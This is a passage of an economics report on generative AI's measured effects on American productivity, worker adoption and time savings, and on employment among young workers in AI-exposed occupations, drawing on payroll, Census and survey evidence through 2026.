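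The simulation is less reassuring about the long run than the table suggests. Hours recover because, in the model, new products and expanding firms create work for people, which Leontief and Korinek doubt will happen. The simulation also includes only a single gain of 50 percent. Korinek's 2024 paper cites an estimate that better algorithms alone made AI training about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and at that pace a 50 percent gain takes about five months. Training efficiency is not the same as efficiency at office work, but repeated gains could keep pushing hours down before they recovered from the previous loss. In a version where people choose more leisure as they grow richer, hours are still about half a percent lower after 15 years, though a fall in work for that reason would hardly be a harm.

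### What economists and forecasters expect

In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. According to *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), 9 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed, weighted by confidence, and almost two-thirds were uncertain. But about half agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 13 percent disagreed. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote that past innovations had not raised unemployment but that "this time could be different".

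For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected numerical forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, 38 "superforecasters" with strong records of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only small declines in labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work.

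The economists also forecast participation in 2050 under three speeds of AI progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The participation rate in 2025 was 62.6 percent.

| AI progress | Median forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 55.0% |

An ageing population probably explains much of the fall in the slow scenario. The 4.2-point gap between slow and rapid progress, about one adult in 24, is a better guide to the effect economists expect from AI itself. Under rapid progress, forecasts ranged from 45.5 percent at the 10th percentile to 61.0 percent at the 90th. So the typical economist expects fast AI progress to reduce work noticeably, and a minority expects a drop with no peacetime precedent in modern American data.

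Forecasts to 2050 are judgements, and few forecasters have been tested over so long a period, but their disagreements are still informative. Karger and colleagues found that experts differed mainly over how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less over how quickly AI would improve. Another impressive model would therefore not settle the argument. The experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining suits the frictional unemployment that Susskind describes, in which jobs exist but people need help to reach them. It would help much less if there were too few jobs.

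## American productivity since 2022

Generative AI can raise national productivity only if many people use it for a good part of their work and spend the time it saves producing more. American surveys show fairly clearly how many people use it, but much less clearly how it affects their output.

### Adoption at work

Every quarter, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a representative sample of American workers aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who said yes rose from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026).

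Esposito and Zhang compare that share with government figures for computers and the internet at the same age. They measure age from the first usable product, which they date to 1977 for the PC, 1995 for the internet and February 2019 for generative AI, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-generating model. The last column of the table instead measures age from the mass-market version, using the IBM PC of 1981 and ChatGPT, and keeps 1995 for the internet.

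| | Share of workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| PC, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Internet, 2000 | 26% | 5 | 5 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI, mid-2024 | 33% | 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI, mid-2026 | 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

If we count from the release of GPT-2, AI adoption at work is about level with the internet's and far ahead of the PC's. After six years, 42 percent of workers used the internet, and the share was the same after eight. If we count from the release of ChatGPT, AI is ahead of both, since the internet had reached between 16 and 26 percent of workers after three and a half years. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) also counts from each technology's mass-market launch and finds that AI spread at work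 faster than the PC.

So AI is ahead of the PC from either starting date, but it ties with the internet only if the count starts from GPT-2. ChatGPT seems the better starting point, because an ordinary office worker could have done very little with GPT-2, whereas shops sold the early PCs to anyone who could afford one. The comparison favors AI a little with either date, because a worker needed an expensive new machine to start using a PC but only a web browser to try a chatbot.

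Much of the use is also light. In late 2024, 27 percent of workers had used AI for their jobs in the previous week, but only 10 percent had used it every workday. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it for less than 3 percent of job tasks.

A smaller share of firms than of workers report using AI. The Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of employers used AI in September 2023 and 10 percent in October 2025. In November 2025 it changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any business function". The share rose to 17 percent that month and to 24 percent by October 2026. About a third of the apparent rise since 2023 came in the month the question changed.

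Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent said at the start of 2025 that they would use AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. Over 20 percent later expected to use it in the first half of 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports actual use of 17 to 20 percent up to early May, slightly below what firms had expected.

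Bonney, Breaux, Dinlersoz and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. Among adopters, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, which is far short of the reorganisation that factories needed before electric motors raised productivity.

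### Time saved

Bick and colleagues also ask people who used AI for work in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The answers fall into brackets from under one hour to over four, and everyone else is counted as saving no time. By this measure, AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). For a 40-hour week, 2.2 percent is about 53 minutes, averaged over users and non-users.

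Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculate that an hour spent with AI saves about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.

These are people's guesses about a hypothetical week, and nobody checks them against output. People may also not use the time they save to produce more. Someone who finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour reading the news has saved time without producing more, and because the employer still pays for the hour, measured productivity does not change. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* warns that the gains may not appear in the statistics immediately for reasons like this. The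 survey could also understate the gains, because it misses AI that runs without a worker using it, such as an automated phone line.

### The official record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the revised release for the third quarter of 2026, gives these growth rates for labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector:

| Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
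| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Current business cycle, from late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Previous business cycle, late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |

American productivity has clearly grown faster since 2022 than it did between 2007 and 2019. But the recent growth rate is almost exactly the average since 1947, so the slow 2010s look at least as unusual as the years since 2022.

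The 4.9 percent figure is the highest for any quarter since 2020, but it deserves the least weight. The bureau first published 3.6 percent and raised it about a month later, mostly because it revised output upward. Quarterly figures are annualised, which means they show how much productivity would grow in a full year at the same pace. The revision raised growth within the quarter from 0.9 to about 1.2 percent, and annualising turned that 0.3-point difference into 1.3 points. Growth over the whole year rose only from 2.1 to 2.4 percent.

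Productivity estimates are also revised down. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reported a first estimate of 2.8 percent labor productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025. By March 2026 the estimate was 1.8 percent, according to Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

A single quarter's data can undercut sceptics' claims as easily as enthusiasts'. *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, by the economist Dean Baker, argued that productivity growth had slumped again, averaging 1.1 percent over three quarters, one of which was an estimate. The quarter with 4.9 percent growth followed within months.

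The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly accounts separate total factor productivity (TFP) from the contributions of equipment and workers' skills. The figures below, from its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), are in percent a year and cover private nonfarm business.

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
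| Hours worked | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Capital | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

TFP growth halved between 2024 and 2025, while AI use was rising. One year proves little, but this counts against the view that AI was already the main force behind productivity growth. Capital grew no faster in 2025 than in 2024, which is surprising given how much companies are spending on data centres. In 2024, the latest year with detailed figures, computers and other information equipment contributed only 0.3 percentage points of capital's 2.7 percent growth.

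### How much of the pickup saved time could explain

The time-saving survey gives a rough bound on AI's contribution. If workers had turned every saved hour into output, AI would have raised output per hour by about 2.2 percent between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026, or roughly 0.6 points a year.

American labour productivity grew 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Even on the generous assumption, AI accounts for little more than half of that 1.1-point increase.

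A more cautious conversion of hours saved into productivity gives a smaller gain. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, estimated that AI was saving 1.6 percent of work hours. In a standard model of production, that saving implied a 1.3 percent rise in labour productivity since ChatGPT's release, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. At the same ratio, saving 2.2 percent of hours would raise productivity by about 1.8 percent, or 0.5 percentage points a year.

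How much of the acceleration AI could explain also depends on the baseline. Syverson measures a rise in productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent since mid-2022, and 0.6 points would be most of that 0.7-point increase. The bound also covers only time that workers notice saving. It leaves out new products, fully automated systems and any boost from building data centres, so AI's true contribution could in principle be larger. Nobody has yet measured those channels well enough to say how much they add.

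### Acemoglu's formula and his 2024 estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low forecast of AI's effect on productivity. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. If a task takes up 1 percent of all costs and becomes 15 percent cheaper, the economy can make the same things with 0.15 percent fewer resources and use the savings to make more. Adding up these savings over every affected task gives the rise in total factor productivity.

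Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably affect just under 5 percent of the economy's work within ten years, with savings of about 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Other economists use larger inputs and get much higher estimates. Antonin Bergeaud's study, the most optimistic in a list that Baker cites, puts the gain at 0.3 to 0.6 points a year.

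The survey of saved time can be used to check the forecast. Labour receives about 53 percent of output, a record low, so saving 2.2 percent of labour cuts total costs by about 1.2 percent (0.53 × 2.2). If workers' reports are right and the saved time became output, AI raised productivity more in three and a half years than Acemoglu expected it to in ten. That pace, about 0.3 percentage points a year, would be at the bottom of Bergeaud's range. Accurate reports and the conversion of saved time into output are both big assumptions, and the calculation leaves out what firms paid for the AI.

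Acemoglu's number is best read as a forecast based on evidence from 2023 and early 2024. His formula has held up better than its inputs. The formula's main limitation is that it takes the list of tasks as given, so it leaves out new products and new kinds of work, which mattered a great deal in earlier technology booms.

### An early payoff or a one-time adjustment

Erik Brynjolfsson has made the strongest public case that AI has begun to raise American productivity. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters were tracking fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent. More output from barely more workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson calculated that it had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. According to Fortune (2026), he concluded that the economy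 was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes his argument at length.

By March, the bureau put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1 percent and had cut its estimate of fourth-quarter business output growth from 2.6 to 1.5 percent. The 2025 productivity rate is still well above the 1.4 percent average Brynjolfsson used, but the surge is only about half the size he described.

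The job count may also be flawed. The bureau corrects its monthly figures each year against state unemployment-insurance records, which leave out unauthorised immigrants even when employers count them in surveys. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) suggests that this gap may have grown in 2024 and 2025. If so, the correction removed people who were working, making productivity look higher than it was.

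Brynjolfsson has a modest stake in the outcome because he bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year so far, so he needs only about 0.8 percent a year from here to win. Winning would not show that AI caused the growth. Daniel Rock, who also helped develop the J-curve theory, expects Brynjolfsson to win too, but credits the machine learning of the 2010s. Rock thinks generative AI is too young to show up in national figures, according to geekway in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

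Luck thinks the pickup mostly reflects firms shedding workers they no longer needed. During the pandemic, many firms kept more staff than they had work for because they expected demand to return, a practice economists call labour hoarding. If a firm employs 100 people to make 900 units but needs only 90, letting 10 go raises output per worker from 9 units to 10, an 11 percent gain with no new technology. The firm can make this gain only once, so the growth should fade.

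Luck's first piece of evidence is that productivity growth rose mainly because hours grew more slowly. Compared with 2013 to 2019, labour input grew about 1.3 points a year more slowly through 2025, while output grew at nearly the same pace. But this result depends on the years he compares. In the bureau's yearly accounts, hours grew by 0.5 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, almost the same as in 2007 to 2019, while output growth rose from 2.1 to 2.7 percent a year. Neither comparison is clean, since the first starts after the worst of the financial crisis and the second spans both the crisis and the pandemic.

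Slow growth in hours also doesn't rule out technology as a cause of productivity growth. From 2000 to 2007 hours grew by only 0.1 percent a year, yet labour productivity and TFP both grew faster than in any of the table's other multi-year periods. Part of that growth was recovery from the 2001 recession, but those years also include the second half of the computer boom. And if AI were replacing workers, one would expect hiring to be slow.

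The second piece of evidence is a measure of TFP from the San Francisco Fed that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew by 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. This is the strongest evidence against the optimists, but it covers one year of a series that requires a lot of estimation, and the bureau's unadjusted measure grew by 0.8 percent in 2025.

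Optimists can answer with the J-curve, in which firms' unmeasured spending on reorganisation makes productivity look lower than it is. Luck partly concedes this, noting that slower capital growth is hard to reconcile with a technology boom unless the accounts badly mismeasure intangible investment. But the J-curve argument is hard to reconcile with Brynjolfsson's view that firms are already harvesting the gains. If firms are still in the dip, measured productivity should be depressed, whereas the headline figure is up. Some firms could be reaping gains while others are still investing, but nobody has shown that this mix produces these numbers. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where on the curve the economy is.

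The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Syverson dates the acceleration to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while spending on AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive employers. Syverson adds that AI could be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

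### Comparison with the 1990s

Luck's comparison with the internet boom is sounder than his arithmetic on hours. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose too. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output grew by an ordinary 2.6 percent. Capital also grew much faster in the 1990s, at 4.7 percent a year.

One could object that AI today resembles the PC around 1990, before its benefits reached the statistics. Luck replies that output then grew by about 3 percent a year with hours rising, whereas hours are now falling. Hours fell by only 0.1 percent in 2024 and have risen slightly since, but they are growing far more slowly than in the early PC years, partly because the population is ageing. Those years also showed no productivity pickup.

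The current pickup in productivity growth is real but unremarkable compared with those from earlier technologies. It has lasted about four years, at a rate below the nearly 3 percent of 1995 to 2004. Syverson calculates that growth of 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 would leave GDP per person about 7 percent higher after a decade, a substantial gain with several precedents. Baker argues that current share prices imply growth of 4 to 5 percent, which would be unprecedented over a long period.

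### What industries show

If AI were behind the pickup, the industries that use it most should have gained most. Luck tested six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or which saw productivity speed up through 2024. The extent to which an industry had held on to surplus workers did predict the cuts in hours, even when Luck controlled for each AI measure.

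The evidence for hoarding is stronger than the evidence against an AI effect. The industry data end in 2024, when AI was saving about 1.4 percent of work hours, so any differences it caused between industries would have been too small to distinguish from other changes after the pandemic. Luck claims only to rule out effects large enough to change productivity across whole industries by 2024. But the effects of hoarding in 2020 and 2021 should have ended by now, and productivity still grew 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hours rose only 0.2 percent.

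Other comparisons offer slight evidence that AI has raised productivity. Bick and colleagues found in 2025 that industries reporting time savings from AI one percentage point higher had productivity growth about 2.7 percentage points faster. The correlation was weak, at 0.32, and they did not claim that AI caused the faster growth. The difference also seems too large to be explained by time savings alone, because saving 1 percent of hours should raise output per hour by about 1 percent. Industries that were already doing well may have adopted AI sooner.

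Syverson compared sectors using data to 2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to have a larger rise in their contribution to national productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with little AI use and a large acceleration. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is "thin statistical ice". The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity rose another 2.9 percent in retail and 4.4 percent in wholesale in 2025, while hours worked fell in both. Retail and wholesale account for a large part of the recent productivity growth, and chatbots are unlikely to explain most of their gains.

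The newest figures are better for the optimists. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector*, a FRED Blog post from October 2026, reported that productivity in information, which includes software and data processing, has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Information is among the heaviest users of AI, so we would expect early gains from AI to appear there. But the sector employs few people, and a sector with 2 percent of the country's work hours would add only about 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth if its own productivity rose 10 percent in a year.

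The federal budget depends on who is right about the productivity pickup. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its main forecast for the first time. It estimates that if productivity growth falls short by 0.1 percentage points a year, deficits will rise by about $300 billion over a decade. Luck calculates that the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more than planned if the part of the pickup he attributes to hours disappeared, and about $1.1 trillion more if half of it did.

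## Young American workers in jobs exposed to AI

AI could change who gets hired well before it changes national productivity or total employment. When employers reduce staff by hiring fewer people, as banks could with tellers, the losses fall mostly on people starting their careers. The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment in the US concerns people in their early twenties, though economists disagree about how much of the decline in their employment AI explains.

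### The payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. The paper follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The first version appeared in August 2025 and the latest revision in August 2026. ADP gives money to the authors' laboratory at Stanford.

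The three economists match job titles to occupations and sort these into five groups by exposure, using the GPT-4 scores described earlier. A task counts fully towards an occupation's score if GPT-4 alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if GPT-4 would also need extra software. Software developers, bookkeepers and receptionists score high, while cleaners and manual labourers score low.

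The table shows how employment changed from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |

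The headline figure of 19 percent comes from the two middle rows for young workers. For every 100 young workers in each set of occupations in 2022, there were 89 in the exposed set by 2026 and 110 in the other. If the exposed set had grown as fast as the other, it would also have had 110, so its employment is 19 percent lower than it would have been (89/110 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper led with 13 and 16 percent, but those came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm, so 13, 16 and 19 do not form a trend.

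The 19 percent is a gap between exposed jobs and other jobs, so it can overstate the loss of exposed jobs. When a young person who would have become a bookkeeper becomes a care worker instead, employment falls in the first group and rises in the second. About 57 percent of young workers were in exposed jobs in 2022, so of every 100 young workers, 57 were in exposed jobs and 43 in other jobs. By 2026 those numbers were 50.7 and 47.3, or 98 in total. If total youth employment would also have been 98 without AI, and exposed jobs had kept their 57 percent share, they would have employed 55.9 young workers. The actual figure is 9 percent lower. So even if AI caused the whole gap, it may have removed closer to a tenth of young people's exposed jobs than a fifth.

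### Hiring, kinds of use and experience

Since 2022, both hiring and departures have fallen across age groups and exposure levels, a pattern economists call a "low hire, low fire" market. The gap opened because hiring of young workers in exposed jobs fell further behind hiring of other workers. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave more often than others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare types of AI use, using Anthropic's data on how people in each occupation use its chatbot Claude. Anthropic classes each use as automating a task or complementing the person doing it. Having Claude write a whole customer reply would count as automation, while asking it to criticise a draft would count as complementary use. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, 3.6 points lower for those aged 26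 to 30, and less than 1 point lower for those over 50. Complementary use had no clear link to young workers' employment, but it was associated with 2.4 points higher growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

Their explanation is that AI substitutes for knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate knows, and complements knowledge gained through practice. In their data, employment of young workers did grow more slowly in jobs that rely on formal knowledge. However, they measure formal knowledge partly by the education a job requires, and the pattern is no longer statistically clear once they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The link between practical experience and employment growth among older workers remains after that adjustment.

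Base salaries for new hires and existing staff moved similarly in jobs exposed and unexposed to AI, or differed by small amounts. The records exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

Employment of young workers in the most exposed group also fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19 percent. By region, it fell about 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South. That fits an AI effect, but the West also has many of the technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic.

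### The authors' caveats and their replies

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. One way to test other explanations is to compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, after several such adjustments. It covers firms in the records since 2018.

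| Adjustment for | Gap, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the gap and leaves it only marginally statistically significant. The paper argues that education may be the channel through which AI works, since AI is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the true effect. If something else hurt the job market for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. The data cannot settle this, but the paper's argument is supported by the fact that, among occupations that employ few graduates, exposed jobs also lost young workers.

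The gap was already changing before ChatGPT's release. Compared with the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a note by the same authors, argues that the first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by late 2022, while the other 17 took exposed jobs below their starting level. This counts against the simplest over-hiring explanation, that firms were only undoing their pandemic hiring, but over-hiring could still have reduced the recruitment of beginners. Someone hired at 23 in 2021 was 28 in 2026, and few people were leaving their jobs, so a firm could still have too many staff in their late twenties and little reason to hire younger workers.

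Higher interest rates are the main alternative explanation for the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* challenged the payroll study partly for this reason. David Deming, one of the economists who run the survey of AI use at work, said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the employment gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and then fell, and that occupations more exposed to AI were, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates. Their sensitivity measure uses monetary shocks from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates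 affected software companies and consultancies.

The hardest caveat to answer is that the 19 percent finding describes ADP's clients, and the national figure is probably smaller. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, whose confidence interval ran from a gap of 5.5 points to a small gain for exposed workers. The two sources agree closely within professional services, information and finance, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young exposed workers gaining ground. A 2024 change in the bureau's population weights explains part of the discrepancy. The rest may be because ADP's clients are larger than average, and people they turned away may have found similar work elsewhere.

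### Government payroll data and the mix of occupations

The closest check on the ADP result is *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on records that employers file with the government. It groups jobs by industry and state instead of by occupation. Tucker finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Higher interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025, but Tucker finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring.

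Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when very few employers were using AI, so AI use does not easily explain the sudden drop. Some firms may have stopped recruiting because they expected to need fewer juniors, but a slump that had already begun would produce much the same pattern.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a similar pattern by age in March 2026. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) links exposure to falling employment only among younger workers and reports at most a slight effect on overall unemployment.

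Studies of the whole workforce show much less. Yale's Budget Lab tracks how the mix of American occupations has changed since ChatGPT. The usual measure is a dissimilarity index, the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If clerks went from 20 to 18 percent of the workforce and nurses from 10 to 12, and nothing else changed, the index would be 2. In October 2025, after 33 months of data, the researchers described the labour market as broadly stable in their summary for Brookings. The mix was changing, but largely as it had before AI, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*.

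The tracker compares this with the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the June 2026 update found that change was slightly sharper in the months after AI's launch than after the earlier technologies, but followed a broadly similar path. It found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. By this measure, AI so far looks similar to earlier booms. But computers changed the mix of jobs over decades, so we would expect the first few years to match whether AI's eventual effect is modest or large.

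The tracker and the ADP study can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold under 10 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample, and 57 percent of these workers were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall among young workers in those groups comes to at most about 1 percent of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). In a measure covering every age and occupation, that would be hard to distinguish from changes with other causes.

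### Recent graduates

A hiring slowdown should affect people leaving college most directly. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compare summer 2026 with earlier summers. They expected summer 2026 to be the first in which AI was used widely enough at work for an effect to show.

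Unemployment among young graduates did not rise in a statistically clear way compared with the previous four years, older graduates, or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out, the rate was nearly two points higher, but there was still no clear increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations where remote work is possible.

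The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series also doubts that AI is driving the weak job market for young workers. Unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. The institute blames a low rate of hiring across the economy. This plausibly explains the general slump, but the slump could be hiding an additional effect of AI on some graduates.

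Unemployment also misses some of the harm to graduates, because a programmer who takes a job in a café counts as employed. A second Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), co-written by Tucker, looks at earnings as well and finds larger effects. It scores each college major by the jobs its graduates took before generative AI spread, so that the score doesn't change when AI alters graduates' choices. For example, if 60 percent of a major's graduates went into an occupation with an exposure score of 0.8 and 40 percent into one scoring 0.3, the major would score 0.6. Among new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

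The youngest would-be telephone operators similarly found other work, typically in occupations that paid less. But one weakness in the comparison of majors is that the exposed majors probably include many whose graduates go into the technology industry. That industry expanded unusually fast in the early 2020s and then weakened, so those graduates would have faced a poor job market even without AI.

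### Asking workers

Another approach is to ask people whether they have lost a job to AI. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans from 30 July to 4 August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion.

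The 3 percent is roughly 38 people, and about as many were unsure. The sample excluded anyone without a job, so it missed displaced workers who hadn't found new work. The survey also can't detect the effect in the ADP records, because someone who was never hired hasn't lost a job. Workers may also not know why their employer let them go. Dixon, who describes himself as an AI pessimist, was surprised that the figure was so low. The survey is good evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI but weak evidence about hiring.

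In a survey by Epoch AI, a research group, one worker in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor, most often analysing data. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, this is task displacement, but an office could reassign many small tasks without cutting a job.

Official records of job loss do not depend on who answers a survey. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use unemployment insurance claims in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they find suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. But claims, like Dixon's question, mainly capture people who had been employed.

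### How much job loss the null results allow

The Budget Lab's finding of no clear effect is reassuring only if its data could have detected one. Meng and Chen test this by estimating how large a job loss could fall within the margin of error. They compare that loss with full conversion, in which employers turn every hour AI saves into job cuts. AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours, so full conversion would eliminate about one job in 45.

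The calculation, using their re-estimate of the Budget Lab's comparison, runs as follows:

1. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew about 1.3 percent faster than in the others. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 percent slower to 7.6 percent faster.
2. Workers in the more exposed occupations spend more of their time using AI. Meng and Chen's figures imply a difference of about 12.8 percentage points of work time.
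3. The worst outcome the interval allows is therefore a response of 0.050/0.128, or about 0.39. For each percentage point of work time that people do with AI, employment could have fallen by up to about 0.39 percent.
4. Full conversion would give a response of 0.36, the share of an hour that each hour of AI use saves.
5. Because 0.36 is below 0.39, the data do not exclude full conversion.

At full conversion, employment in the exposed occupations would have fallen about 4.6 percent relative to the others (0.128 × 0.36), which is just inside the interval. Meng and Chen also re-estimated a comparison designed by Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the ADP study. Their result is consistent with a response of up to 0.45, a range that includes the 0.35 implied by full conversion.

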